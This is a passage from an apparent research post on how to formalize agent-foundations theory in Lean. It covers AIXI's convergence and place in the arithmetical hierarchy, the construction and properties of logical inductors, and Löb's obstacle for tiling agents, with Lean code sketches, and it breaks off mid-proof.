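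Mathlib has the convergence theorem for step 3. The project would have to define environments, policies and values, and prove step 1.

The theorem does not apply to AIXI's full class of environments. That class contains an environment in which going left on the first move earns 1 forever and going right earns 0 forever, and another in which the rewards are reversed. No policy does well in both. Catt also cites a proof by Laurent Orseau that AIXI with a fixed prior can't converge to optimal behaviour in every computable environment. The theorem therefore applies to agents built like AIXI but with a narrower class of environments, such as Markov decision processes (environments with a visible state) in which the agent can always get back to any state.

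To apply it to such a class, a project would also need to prove that some policy learns to act well there. Reservoir's *Formalizing Markov Decision Processes in Lean* supplies finite probability and expectations. Zhang's *RL Theory in Lean* formalizes results about linear temporal-difference learning, a standard learning algorithm. Neither includes AIXI's history-based environments.

### A negative target: how uncomputable is AIXI?

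The arithmetical hierarchy classifies problems by the quantifiers needed to state them in terms of a computable test S. A Σ⁰₁ problem, such as whether program k halts, has the form "there exists i such that S(k, i)". A Π⁰₂ problem, such as whether program k halts on every input, has the form "for every i there exists j such that S(k, i, j)". Higher levels have more alternations between the two quantifiers, and a Δ⁰ₙ problem has both a Σ⁰ₙ form and a Π⁰ₙ form. Δ⁰₁ problems are the computable ones. Δ⁰₂ problems are limit computable, meaning a program can keep revising its answer until it settles on the right one, though there may be no computable way to tell when it has.

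Leike and Hutter found upper and lower bounds for AIXI's place in this hierarchy. With discounting, they are:

| Agent | Optimal policy | Policy within ε of optimal |
|---|---|---|
| AIXI, iterative value | in Δ⁰₄, Π⁰₂-hard | in Δ⁰₃, Π⁰₂-hard |
| AIXI, recursive value | in Δ⁰₃, Σ⁰₁-hard | in Δ⁰₂, Σ⁰₁-hard |
| Agent that knows the true, computable environment | in Δ⁰₂ | in Δ⁰₁ |

A problem is "Π⁰₂-hard" if it is at least as hard as every Π⁰₂ problem. The iterative value is harder because it depends on whether percepts keep arriving forever, which is a question of the form "for every i there exists j".

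The columns differ because actions can tie in value. Under the recursive definition, a program with a halting oracle can calculate the value of each action to any precision. Calculating the values to within ε/2 and taking the action with the largest result gives a policy within ε of optimal. Computing an exactly optimal policy with a tie-breaking rule also requires recognizing when two values are equal, which no finite precision can establish.

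Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is not limit computable. Their table supports this for the iterative definition with discounting, where the problem is Π⁰₂-hard and so can't be in Δ⁰₂. For the recursive definition, the bounds don't settle whether the exact policy is limit computable. The hardness results for AIXI are for a specific universal machine, so a faithful formal statement would begin "there exists a universal machine such that…", not "for every universal machine".

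Stating the hierarchy in Lean takes a few lines, because the definition uses quantifiers over a computable test. Mathlib already has the reductions that hardness proofs use. The project would still have to build the mixture over environments and prove that sums, products and quotients of real-valued functions stay at the right level of the hierarchy.

The oracle argument needs more formal groundwork. The Lean project for *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) lists the standard representation of oracle machines and a general form of the limit lemma as unfinished. The limit lemma connects oracles to answers that a program keeps revising.

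An easier negative result to formalize would be that AIXI's behavior depends on its prior. Let π be any computable policy, even one that always does nothing, and let ε be a small positive number. Let ν be an environment that behaves like ξ while the agent follows π, but gives reward 0 forever after the first deviation. Suppose the agent's prior is ½ν + (ε/2)ξ. Both parts make the same predictions while the agent follows π, so their relative weights stay at 1 to ε. Deviating has value at most ε/(1 + ε), so the agent keeps following π as long as the value of π under ξ is more than ε. The new prior still dominates every hypothesis up to a constant factor, so it is as universal as the old one.

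Changing the universal machine only adds a constant to the error bound for prediction, but it can determine AIXI's behavior indefinitely. The proof of the AIXI result requires the same definitions as the self-optimization theorem, plus a check that ν is lower semicomputable.

### What later work could reuse

Formalization would most directly benefit the forum sequence *AIXI Agent foundations*, which argues that the theory of AIXI should be a central paradigm for agent foundations and that researchers should state AIXI's supposed limitations rigorously within that theory. One common complaint is that AIXI stands outside its environment and is far larger than any real agent. The sequence predicts that many of the limitations can be repaired or will never arise in practice. Such arguments depend on details like how histories that end are treated, so shared formal definitions would help people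 tell whether two results are about the same agent.

The value function also leads towards infra-Bayesianism. When a semimeasure leaves some probability unassigned, each way of assigning it gives a different probability distribution. If rewards are never negative, the recursive value can be read as the expected reward under the worst of these distributions. *I “invented” semimeasure theory and all I got was imprecise probability theory* starts from the two value functions and arrives at imprecise probability, which works with sets of distributions much as infra-Bayesianism does.

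Dominance is probably the most reusable lemma. *Universal AI as Imitation* proves a finite bound on the total divergence between a Solomonoff-based agent's actions and those of the target it imitates, which is the same kind of guarantee as the convergence theorem. A library that stated dominance for environments with actions as well as for passive sequences could support proofs about both this agent and AIXI.

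## What would it take to formalize logical induction?

Logical induction is a theory of reasoners that, unlike the one in Solomonoff induction, can't instantly work out what every hypothesis implies. Someone may know exactly which program a computer is running and still be unsure what it will print, because working that out would take too long. Probability theory doesn't allow this kind of doubt. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, that fact follows from 1 + 1 = 2, so the laws of probability require anyone to be at least as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2.

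*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) treats a reasoner's probabilities as prices and requires that no efficient betting strategy can make unlimited money from them at limited risk. It constructs a program that meets this requirement, called a logical inductor, and derives many other properties from the requirement. No formalization of the theory appears to be public as of early October 2026, though a small personal repository would be easy to miss. The paper is about 130 pages long, but the proof that a logical inductor exists takes up only about 16 of them, with seven pages of definitions (from page 14) and nine of construction (from page 49).

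### Prices, traders and exploitation

The requirement, called the logical induction criterion, depends on five definitions:

- A market gives every sentence φ a price between 0 and 1 on every day n. A share of φ pays $1 if φ is true and nothing otherwise, so a price of 0.7 means a probability of 70%. The prices are rational, and a program can compute them.
- A deductive process is a computable, growing sequence of finite sets of sentences, D₁ ⊆ D₂ ⊆ …. For example, Dₙ might contain every theorem of Peano arithmetic (a standard set of axioms for the natural numbers) with a proof of at most n characters.
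- A world makes every sentence true or false. It is plausible on day n if it treats "and", "or" and "not" correctly and makes everything in Dₙ true. A plausible world may still be mathematically impossible, as long as nothing in Dₙ rules it out yet.
- A trading strategy for day n lists finitely many sentences and how many shares of each to buy or sell. Each number is an "expressible feature", a continuous function of the prices up to and including day n. Features combine prices and rational numbers using addition, multiplication, the maximum of two values, and 1/max(1, x).
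- A trader is a sequence of strategies, one for each day.

A trader's net worth in a given world is the sum, over all its trades so far, of the number of shares times the difference between what a share pays and what it cost. A trader exploits the market if its net worths, over all days and all worlds plausible on those days, are bounded below but not above. A market is a logical inductor over D if no polynomial-time trader exploits it.

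Suppose a trader buys 10 shares of φ at 20 cents and 10 shares of ψ at 30 cents, paying $5 in total. If D then proves "φ or ψ", at least one of them is true in every plausible world. The shares are worth at least $10, so the trader is at least $5 ahead, even if nobody ever finds out which sentence is true.

The definition of exploitation is short in Lean:

```lean
abbrev Prices (S : Type*) := ℕ → S → ℝ

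structure Strategy (S : Type*) (n : ℕ) where
  support : Finset S
  shares : Prices S → S → ℝ
  cont : Continuous shares
  past : ∀ P Q, (∀ i ≤ n, P i = Q i) → shares P = shares Q

def gain {S : Type*} {n : ℕ} (T : Strategy S n)
    (P : Prices S) (w : S → Bool) : ℝ :=
  ∑ φ ∈ T.support, T.shares P φ * ((if w φ then (1 : ℝ) else 0) - P n φ)

def Exploits {S : Type*} (T : ∀ n, Strategy S n) (P : Prices S)
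    (plausible : ℕ → Set (S → Bool)) : Prop :=
  let worth := {x : ℝ | ∃ n, ∃ w ∈ plausible n,
    x = ∑ i ∈ Finset.range (n + 1), gain (T i) P w}
  BddBelow worth ∧ ¬ BddAbove worth
```

Here `S` is the type of sentences, `gain` is the profit from one day's trade in the world `w`, and `past` prevents a strategy from using future prices. This version allows any continuous strategy and real-valued prices. It involves no logic until `plausible` is defined from a deductive process.

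A formal definition of logical induction can be tested on a market that prices every true sentence at 1 and every false one at 0. A trader can exploit this market, so a definition that counts it as a logical inductor would be wrong. The trader takes a list of false statements about the outputs of very slow programs and buys one share of the nth statement on day n. The shares are free, so its net worth never falls below zero. If D refutes the statements more and more slowly, the number bought but not yet refuted grows without limit. The trader's net worth grows with it in a world where all the unrefuted statements are true, and that world is plausible if D hasn't ruled out the combination. Exploitation is defined by net worth in plausible worlds, so the trader exploits the market even though its shares never pay out.

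### MarketMaker and Brouwer's theorem

The construction begins with an algorithm called MarketMaker. It takes a strategy for day n and finds prices at which that strategy gains at most 2⁻ⁿ in any world, plausible or not. If MarketMaker sets prices against the same trader every day, that trader's total gain stays below $1, so it can't exploit the market.

To show that such prices exist, let V be a list of prices for the sentences that the strategy trades, and let T(V)[φ] be the number of shares of φ that it buys at those prices, which is negative if it sells. Adjust each price by the number of shares and cut off the result at 0 and 1:

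fix(V)(φ) = max(0, min(1, V(φ) + T(V)[φ])).

With k sentences, the possible price lists form a k-dimensional cube, and fix is a continuous map from this cube to itself. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that some V satisfies fix(V) = V. At those prices, any sentence the strategy still buys must cost $1 and any sentence it still sells must cost $0, so neither trade can make a profit in any world.

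A market with one sentence, at price p, shows the possibilities:

- A trader that buys 0.7 − p shares gives fix(p) = 0.7 for every p. The price is 0.7, and the trader does nothing.
- A trader that always buys one share gives fix(p) = 1. It pays $1 for something worth at most $1.
- A trader that buys one share when p is below 0.5 and sells one otherwise gives fix(p) = 1 below 0.5 and fix(p) = 0 from 0.5 upwards. No price is stable, which is why strategies must be continuous.

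MarketMaker can't always return the exact fixed point, because it may be irrational. For example, a trader that buys 0.5 − p² shares has a fixed point at p = 1/√2, or about 0.7071. At a price of 0.7, it buys 0.01 shares and gains at most 0.01 × 0.3 = 0.003. That is within the limit of 2⁻⁸ (about 0.0039) on day 8, but not within the limit on day 9. MarketMaker therefore tries all lists of rational prices in turn until one works. By continuity, every list close enough to the fixed point works, so the search ends. The search is far too slow in practice, since 20 sentences with prices in tenths give 11²⁰ lists, or about 7 × 10²⁰.

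Vladimir Vovk, Akimichi Takemura and Glenn Shafer introduced the one-sentence case in 2005 as defensive forecasting. A forecaster announces the probability of an event, and a sceptic bets for or against it. If the bet depends continuously on the forecast, the forecaster can choose a probability at which the sceptic can't win. The proof needs only the intermediate value theorem. MarketMaker extends the idea to many sentences at once, including some that nobody will ever prove or disprove.

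With many sentences and arbitrary continuous strategies, the existence of MarketMaker's exact prices implies Brouwer's theorem, so no proof can avoid it. For any continuous map f from the cube to itself, there is a trader that buys f(V) − V shares of each sentence at prices V. If the trader can't gain in any world at these prices, any sentence it buys must cost $1. Then f(V) would be above 1 for that sentence, which is impossible. Similarly, the trader can't sell any sentence, so f(V) = V.

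HOL Light and Isabelle have had proofs of Brouwer's theorem for many years. These proofs use a lemma by Harold Kuhn, which suits this application because it works directly on a cube. The proof divides the cube into a fine grid and records whether the map raises or lowers each coordinate at each grid point. Kuhn's lemma gives a small cell where, for every coordinate, the map raises it at one corner and lowers it at another, so by continuity the map barely moves points in that cell. For the trader that buys 0.5 − p² shares and a grid of tenths, the cell runs from 0.7, where the price rises, to 0.8, where it falls.

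Brendan Seamas Murphy proved Brouwer's theorem in Lean 3 using algebraic topology, but current Lean projects can't import Lean 3 proofs. Mathlib lacked the theorem for years, so anyone starting a new project should first check whether a Lean 4 proof now exists. If not, Kuhn's lemma is probably the better route, because it involves only finite combinatorics and MarketMaker's approximate prices don't require an exact fixed point.

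### Budgeter, TradingFirm and LIA

MarketMaker defeats one trader, but the criterion requires a single market that defeats all of them. Adding up all the traders' strategies isn't enough, because one trader's unlimited losses could offset another's unlimited profits.

Budgeter solves this by capping losses. Given a trader and a budget of b dollars, it scales down each trade so that the trader can't end the day below −b in any plausible world. If the original trader's net worth has reached −b or less in a world that was plausible on an earlier day, Budgeter cancels all later trades. Suppose a trader with a $1 budget tries to buy one share of an undecided sentence each day at 60 cents. It buys a full share on day 1. On day 2 it has only 40 cents left to lose, so Budgeter reduces its order to two thirds of a share. From day 3 it buys nothing, even if D then proves the sentence. Budgeter doesn't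 change the trades of a trader whose net worth never falls as low as −b.

TradingFirm combines all efficient traders into one. It lets the kth trader on a list join on day k and runs a copy of each with every whole-number budget b, multiplying that copy's trades by 2^(−k−b). Together, the copies can lose at most Σ 2^(−k−b) · b = 2 dollars in any plausible world. If some trader exploits the market, one of its budgeted copies does too. TradingFirm then earns a fixed fraction of that copy's unlimited profits and loses at most $2 on the other copies, so it also exploits the market.

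The logical induction algorithm, LIA, feeds TradingFirm's strategy to MarketMaker every day. MarketMaker keeps TradingFirm's gains below $1, so TradingFirm can't exploit the market, and therefore neither can any trader on the list.

Two traders from the one-sentence market show how this works. Let the first trader on the list buy 0.7 − p shares and the third always buy one share, while the others do nothing. On day 3 the budgets don't affect anything yet, so the traders' total weights are 1/2 and 1/8, and TradingFirm buys

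(0.7 − p)/2 + 1/8 = 0.475 − p/2

shares. MarketMaker can set the price to 0.95, where the first trader sells 1/8 of a share and the third buys it. If D never decides the sentence, the third trader's copies run out of money one budget at a time, and the price drifts back towards 0.7. If D proves it, the first trader's copies run out instead, and the price moves towards 1.

In Lean, Budgeter's definition would need a value even when D is inconsistent. No world is plausible in that case, so the formula takes the minimum of an empty set. Lean's convention is that the infimum of the empty set of real numbers is 0, which stops all trading. The theorem still holds, because plausible net worths then come from only finitely many days and every market satisfies the logical induction criterion.

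| Step | Available in Mathlib | Work for the project |
|---|---|---|
| MarketMaker | Continuity, compactness, finite sums | Brouwer's theorem or Kuhn's lemma, unless a Lean 4 proof exists |
| Budgeter | Minima of finitely many continuous functions | A proof that a strategy's value depends on only finitely many truth values |
| TradingFirm | Infinite series | A bound on each trader's trades, which makes each day's sum finite |
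| LIA | Recursion on the day number | Little beyond combining the lemmas |

### Existence against a list of traders

The smallest useful target leaves out computation altogether:

```lean
theorem exists_inductor {S : Type*} (T : ℕ → ∀ n, Strategy S n)
    (plausible : ℕ → Set (S → Bool)) (h : Antitone plausible) :
    ∃ P : Prices S, (∀ n φ, P n φ ∈ Set.Icc (0 : ℝ) 1) ∧
      ∀ k, ¬ Exploits (T k) P plausible := by
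  sorry
```

The theorem is that for any countable list of traders, there is a market with prices between 0 and 1 that none of them can exploit. The condition `Antitone plausible` means that a world never becomes plausible again once D has ruled it out. The proof needs no Turing machines, no language for features and no logic. Because MarketMaker can return exact real prices, the proof also doesn't need the search for rational prices or most of the construction's arguments about what a program can check.

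Proving this target would still check how the fixed point, the budgets and the infinite sum fit together. But it would not show whether a computer could calculate the prices, which is much of why the original theorem is interesting. Garrabrant and colleagues wanted a method of assigning probabilities that someone could run in principle, and some earlier proposals don't meet that requirement because no program can even approximate them.

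### A computable logical inductor

For a computable market, strategies have to be data that a program can read. The natural way to write features in Lean is as syntax trees:

```lean
inductive Feature (S : Type)
  | price (day : ℕ) (φ : S)
  | const (q : ℚ)
  | add (x y : Feature S)
  | mul (x y : Feature S)
  | max (x y : Feature S)
  | safeInv (x : Feature S)   -- 1 / max(1, x)
```

A function would evaluate a feature at given prices, and an induction over the tree would prove that the result is continuous. Sentences also need a syntax. Garrabrant and colleagues treat each first-order sentence as built with "and", "or" and "not" from "prime" sentences, such as equations and statements beginning with "there exists". A truth table for the finitely many prime sentences involved then determines which truth values are plausible on a given day.

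The project would also have to prove, one operation at a time, that evaluation, the truth-table check and the search over prices are computable in Mathlib's sense. The proof that the search ends can use Brouwer's theorem and all of Lean's classical axioms, since the program only has to search, not calculate the fixed point itself.

The last ingredient is the list of traders, which Garrabrant and colleagues build from all pairs of a Turing machine M and a polynomial f. The trader for each pair runs M on input n for f(n) steps, uses the output if it is a valid strategy, and otherwise does nothing. Every trader on this list is efficient, and every efficient trader appears on it. The existence theorem depends only on the second fact, because extra traders on the list make the market harder to exploit. A project can therefore skip proving that running M under a time limit is itself efficient,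 which is one of the more tedious results about machine models.

Polynomial time isn't essential either. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), a shorter presentation of the theory, calls it "not crucial to the definition". A project could first prove the theorem for any list of traders that a program can generate, using only Mathlib's definition of computability. It could add polynomial time later, for example from Complexitylib.

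The order of the quantifiers also matters. The printed theorem is that for every deductive process D there is a computable logical inductor. That would allow a different market for each D, designed with foreknowledge of D's theorems. The construction gives a single program that takes any deductive process as input. A formal statement should claim this stronger result, since the point of the theory is to learn from whatever D proves. The proof is the same, but the computability lemmas have to treat the code for D as an input.

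### Provability induction

An existence theorem is easier to prove against fewer traders, but each property theorem depends on particular traders being allowed. Such a theorem is proved by supposing that a market lacks the property, describing a trader that would exploit that market, and checking that the trader is efficient. A project must therefore prove that these traders are efficient, or at least assume that its class of traders contains them.

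Garrabrant and colleagues prove five properties in the main text, in about ten pages starting at page 58. The other proofs are in appendices that run from page 79 to at least page 127. The easiest property to prove is that the price of each sentence converges. If the price of a sentence φ kept moving between 0.4 and 0.6, a trader could repeatedly buy a share near 0.4 and sell it near 0.6, making a profit each time. Its risk would be limited because it would never hold more than one share.

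Provability induction best shows what logical inductors can do. If an efficient program lists theorems φ₁, φ₂, …, then the price of φₙ on day n tends to 1, however long the proofs are. Suppose a slow program always prints 0, 1 or 2, but no general proof of this exists. Each individual claim, that the program prints 0, 1 or 2 on input n, can still be proved by running the program on n. These claims are quick to write down, so for large n a logical inductor gives the nth claim a price near 1 by day n, perhaps long before anyone could finish running the program on that input.

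For the proof, suppose that the price of φₙ on day n is below 0.9 infinitely often.

1. A trader buys shares of φₙ when the price is low. To keep this continuous, its order falls to zero as the price rises from 0.9 to 0.95.
2. It keeps track of its shares in sentences that D hasn't yet proved, and never lets the total exceed one.
3. D eventually proves every φₙ. So if the trader has bought s shares in all, at least s − 1 of them pay $1 in every plausible world.
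4. Each share cost at most 95 cents, so the trader's net worth is at least (s − 1) − 0.95s = 0.05s − 1.
5. Whenever old shares pay out, the trader can buy again, and the price is low infinitely often. So s grows without limit, and the trader exploits the market.

The trader also has to be efficient, but D may be very slow to compute, so on day n the trader spends only a limited number of steps checking which old sentences D has proved. This check may lag behind D, but it eventually finds every proof.

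The syntax trees can grow too large at step 2. The size of each order depends on which earlier orders are still open, and those orders are functions of earlier prices. Written as a tree, the order for day n contains a copy of every open earlier order, so its size can double every day. By day 50 the tree could contain about 280 trillion copies of the first order, and no polynomial-time trader could write it down. Garrabrant and colleagues avoid this by writing strategies as lists of definitions that refer back to earlier ones, as a circuit reuses one gate's output in several places. A Lean project should represent features this way from the beginning. The existence theorem would also be true with plain trees, so a project that started with them might notice the problem only after building much of the library.

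*Logical Induction* derives provability induction from a more general theorem about sequences whose truth values look random, such as claims that the nth digit of π is a 7. Proving provability induction directly, as above, would avoid formalizing the definition of "looks random" and several limits of averages.

The printed proofs contain small errors that don't affect the results. In the proof that limiting prices obey the laws of probability, one line uses the truth value of "not both φ and ψ" instead of that of "φ or ψ", though the next line is correct. Lean would reject this error. The proof of the more general theorem shows that a sum is unbounded, then concludes that it is "bounded". This mistake is only in the prose, so a formal proof would not reproduce it.

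Proving some properties also requires a link between proofs and worlds. For example, by the compactness theorem for propositional logic, a sentence that follows from everything D ever proves also follows from what D has proved by some particular day. In Lean, this theorem follows from the compactness of the space of all worlds, which Mathlib already has. A project that preferred to work with formal proofs could use existing developments as a model. Formalized Formal Logic, a Lean project on mathematical logic, lists Floris van Doorn's earlier work in Coq, which proves completeness for a natural deduction system, meaning that every propositional sentence true in all worlds has a proof.

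### Self-trust

The self-trust theorem needs much more, because its sentences are about the market itself. It is roughly that if a logical inductor supposes that it will later give φ a probability above p, it now gives φ a probability of at least p. Let f(n) be a later day than n. In symbols, with day n's expectation written Eₙ, the theorem is

Eₙ(1(φₙ) · w) ≳ pₙ · Eₙ(w),

where 1(φₙ) is 1 if φₙ is true and 0 otherwise, and w is a weight that rises continuously from 0 to 1 as the price of φₙ on day f(n) rises just above pₙ. The sign ≳ means that any shortfall on the left tends to zero.

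This statement alone requires several new definitions:

- The language must be able to describe the market's own program. A sentence about the price on day f(n) contains the code for calculating that price, so the inductor can consider the sentence long before it could run the code. D's axioms must also be able to prove what each program outputs. In Lean this means formalizing a theory of arithmetic and the way it represents programs.
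- The inductor needs expectations of numbers that it hasn't calculated. For a number X between 0 and 1, Eₙ(X) is the average of the prices on day n of the sentences "X > 0", "X > 1/n", "X > 2/n" and so on, up to "X > (n − 1)/n".
- The later day f(n) can be far in the future, but a program must be able to calculate it in time polynomial in f(n).
- The thresholds pₙ may depend on the market's prices, through expressible features.

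The proof of self-trust is only about a page long, starting on page 117 of the paper, but the results about expectations take up pages 107 to 113 and use theorems from earlier appendices. A project that stopped at provability induction would need none of the arithmetic, but one that aimed for self-trust would have to plan for it from the beginning, because the type of sentences has to include sentences about programs.

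The weight must also be continuous. Let φₙ be the sentence "on day f(n), the price of φₙ is below 0.5", and let pₙ be just under 0.5. If w were a sharp cutoff, equal to 1 when the later price is at least 0.5 and 0 otherwise, then φₙ would be false whenever w was 1. The left side would tend to zero, and the inequality would fail if the inductor expected the later price to reach 0.5 with some fixed positive probability. The continuous version holds because the later price settles very close to 0.5, where a small change in price makes only a small change in w. Garrabrant and colleagues note that the version with a sharp cutoff is false, so a project could not simplify the weight in this way.

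## What stands in the way of formalizing tiling agents?

A logical inductor trusts its later self only approximately, because it deals in probabilities. Research on tiling agents began with the stricter question of whether an agent that acts only on proof can approve a successor that follows the same rule. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied this at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2012 and 2013. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, the post that announced their paper, says the name refers to the repeating pattern created when an agent approves the construction of very similar agents.

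No tiling theorem appears to have a machine-checked proof as of November 2026, although an old or private one would be easy to miss. However, much of the underlying logic has been machine-checked.

### Löb's theorem and the obstacle

Suppose a program controls a reactor. It takes an action b only if it finds a proof of b → G in a fixed theory T, such as Peano arithmetic, where G means the reactor stays safe. The program must decide whether to hand control to a faster program that follows the same rule. It can't predict which actions the faster program will choose, so it needs a guarantee that for every action b, if T proves b → G, then b → G is true.

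Let □φ be the sentence of arithmetic that means "T proves φ". Martin Löb showed in 1955 that if T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ. The proof needs three facts about T, called the derivability conditions:

- D1: if T proves φ, then T proves □φ.
- D2: T proves □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ).
- D3: T proves □φ → □□φ.

It also needs a self-referential sentence λ for which T proves λ ↔ (□λ → φ). Gödel's diagonal lemma supplies one for every φ. If T proves □φ → φ, then T also proves each of these lines:

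1. λ → (□λ → φ), by the choice of λ.
2. □λ → □(□λ → φ), by D1 and D2.
3. □λ → (□□λ → □φ), by D2 again.
4. □λ → □φ, because D3 gives □□λ.
5. □λ → φ, by the assumption about φ.
6. λ, by the choice of λ.
7. □λ, by D1.
8. φ, from lines 5 and 7.

If T proved that everything it proves is true, it would prove □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1. By Löb's theorem it would then prove 0 = 1, and from that it could prove anything. The same argument gives Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, because □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1 is another way to write that T is consistent.

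The reactor program only needs to trust T's proofs of the sentences b → G, but Löb's theorem applies to each of these sentences too. This creates the Löbian obstacle, where the program can approve its successor only if T already proves that every possible action is safe, including pulling out all the control rods.

The obstacle prevents an agent from fully certifying a successor that relies on the same theory or a stronger one, but the agent can certify a successor whose theory is weaker. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) omits this exception when it describes the obstacle as forbidding the full certification of a successor.

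### A chain that runs out

Let T₀ be Peano arithmetic. Let T₁ be T₀ plus the axioms "if T₀ proves φ, then φ", and let T₂ extend T₁ and T₃ extend T₂ in the same way. An agent that uses T₃ can approve a successor that uses T₂, because T₃ proves that T₂'s theorems are true. That successor can approve one that uses T₁, which can approve one that uses T₀. The last agent can't approve any successor that relies on one of these theories, so the sequence ends after three successors. Each successor can also prove less than the one before, although a successor is usually meant to be more capable.

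Starting higher doesn't remove the limit. An agent whose theory contains all of T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on can approve a successor at any of these levels, but it has to pick one, and each later successor must then use a lower level. Adding more infinite levels on top has the same result, since every descending sequence of ordinals is finite.

### Endless chains and procrastination

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wanted an infinite sequence of agents. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) describes two constructions from their paper in which every agent can justify activating the next and no agent's deductive power falls below a set level.

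The most obvious infinite chain is contradictory. Let each Tₙ be Peano arithmetic plus the axiom "Tₙ₊₁ is consistent", and let V be Peano arithmetic plus "some Tₙ is consistent". Every Tₙ proves V's extra axiom, so V is consistent if any Tₙ is. V therefore proves its own consistency, and by Gödel's second theorem V is inconsistent. Peano arithmetic therefore refutes V's extra axiom, so every Tₙ is inconsistent too.

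A condition can prevent this. Let each Tₙ be Peano arithmetic plus the axioms "if no number up to n codes a contradiction in ZF, then whatever Tₙ₊₁ proves is true". ZF is Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics. The agent on day n can check the condition by calculation, so it trusts its successor. If ZF is consistent, so are all these theories:

1. If ZF had a contradiction with code N, the extra axioms would do nothing from T_N onwards. T_N would be true, so T_{N−1} would be true, and so on down to T₀. ZF can carry out this argument.
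2. If some Tₙ were inconsistent, ZF could verify the contradiction. With step 1, ZF would then prove that ZF has no contradiction.
3. By Gödel's second theorem, a consistent ZF can't prove that.

But agents in this chain may never do anything useful. Suppose the goal is that somebody presses a button on some day, and that each agent puts off pressing whenever it can prove that waiting also achieves the goal. On day n, the agent reasons that its successor will act only on a proof in Tₙ₊₁ that the action achieves the goal, and that such proofs are reliable. It concludes that waiting achieves the goal, so it waits. Every later agent reasons the same way, and nobody presses the button unless someone finds a contradiction in ZF. This is Yudkowsky's procrastination paradox. The theories are consistent, but they prove the false sentence "somebody presses the button".

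One repair is to have Tₙ prove only that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent, under the same condition as before. All the new axioms are then true. Consistency is enough for a safety goal such as "there is never an accident", if the agent's world is a program that it can simulate. If an accident did happen, Tₙ₊₁ could prove it by simulating the world up to that day, so a consistent Tₙ₊₁ couldn't also prove that there is never an accident. Consistency isn't enough for a goal such as "somebody presses the button". If nobody ever does, no simulation of finitely many days shows this, so Tₙ₊₁ could be consistent and still prove that somebody does. These agents can therefore hand over the task of avoiding accidents, but not that of getting the button pressed.

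### Parametric polymorphism

Parametric polymorphism lets every agent use the same theory. Add to Peano arithmetic a new symbol κ, which stands for an unspecified natural number, and call the result T_κ. For every formula φ(x), T_κ has the axiom

if κ > 0 and T_κ proves φ(κ), then φ(κ − 1).

These axioms are true for every natural number κ, by induction. When κ is 0, they require nothing. If they are true when κ is n, then every theorem φ(κ) of T_κ is true when κ is n, which is what the axioms require when κ is n + 1. Löb's theorem is no longer an obstacle, because T_κ proves only that κ = 0 if T_κ is inconsistent.

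Suppose an agent acts at time t only if T_κ proves that the action leads to no accident in the κ steps starting at t.

1. Its successor acts at t + 1 only if T_κ proves that its action leads to no accident in the κ steps starting at t + 1.
2. By the new axioms, if κ > 0, there is in fact no accident in the κ − 1 steps starting at t + 1.
3. If the agent can also prove that step t itself is safe, there is no accident in the κ steps starting at t. If κ = 0, there are no steps to check.

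The agent can therefore approve a successor with exactly its own rule, any number of times. Someone outside the system can also conclude that no accident will ever happen, because the theorem holds for every κ.

The agent gives up a definite horizon. It never proves that κ is at least 1, and adding that as an axiom of T_κ would bring back the contradiction. Like the consistency chain, the construction fails for goals that require something to happen. Suppose each agent has to prove that if κ > 0, somebody eventually presses the button. From a successor's proof of this, the first agent can conclude only that if κ > 1, somebody presses it. So the agent can't justify waiting and has to press the button itself. This avoids procrastination but stops the agent from delegating the job under the same rule.

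### Asking for less than proof

Some later work changes what the agent has to establish. *Paradoxes of rational agency* lets the new agent think but not act, so the original agent still approves each action. For a program that rewrites itself, this could mean restricting which parts of its code it may change. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) changes the logic instead. It points out that several standard logics of knowledge and belief, including S4 and S5, become inconsistent once they contain self-referential sentences. It proposes two replacements that avoid the derivation above.

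Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, study agents that maximize expected utility. They credit Stuart Armstrong with the observation that Löb's obstacle doesn't apply to agents who reason probabilistically, though Armstrong did not go on to prove a tiling theorem. A simple one follows from the value of information. Suppose rain and sun are equally likely. Taking an umbrella is worth 0.6 in either case, and leaving it is worth 1 in sun and 0 in rain. An agent that decides now can expect 0.6. A successor with the same beliefs and values who looks outside first can expect 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.8, so the agent should let the successor decide. In general,

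Σ P(o) · max_a E[U | a, o] ≥ max_a Σ P(o) · E[U | a, o],

where o is what the successor observes, a is an action and U is utility. For finitely many observations and actions, this would be an easy theorem to prove in Lean.

The inequality assumes that the successor's way of choosing affects the outcome only through the action it takes. Suppose a reliable predictor tosses a coin and asks the agent for $100 if it lands tails. If it lands heads, the predictor pays the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid on tails. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth $4,950 on average. A successor who updates on seeing tails will refuse to pay, so the original agent should not approve it. Updateless decision theory deals with such cases by choosing a policy in advance, and Demski and colleagues examine several versions of it.

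They describe their results as sketches, so anyone formalizing them would first have to settle the definitions. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* is further from a theorem because it replaces exact self-verification with approximate trust over a bounded period. Löb's theorem, the finite chain and the truth of T_κ's axioms are already precise enough to formalize.

### Provability inside a proof assistant

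The obstacle itself takes little Lean, if one assumes the derivability conditions:

```lean
structure ReflectiveTheory (S : Type*) where
  imp : S → S → S
  box : S → S
  Proves : S → Prop
  mp : ∀ {a b}, Proves (imp a b) → Proves a → Proves b
  k : ∀ a b, Proves (imp a (imp b a))
  s : ∀ a b c, Proves
    (imp (imp a (imp b c)) (imp (imp a b) (imp a c)))
  d1 : ∀ {a}, Proves a → Proves (box a)
  d2 : ∀ a b, Proves (imp (box (imp a b)) (imp (box a) (box b)))
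  d3 : ∀ a, Proves (imp (box a) (box (box a)))
  diag : ∀ a, ∃ l, Proves (imp l (imp (box l) a)) ∧
    Proves (imp (imp (box l) a) l)

theorem loeb {S : Type*} (T : ReflectiveTheory S) {a : S}
    (h : T.Proves (T.imp (T.box a) a)) : T.Proves a := by
  have trans {x y z : S} (f : T.Proves (T.imp x y))
      (g : T.Proves (T.imp y z)) : T.Proves (T.imp x z) :=
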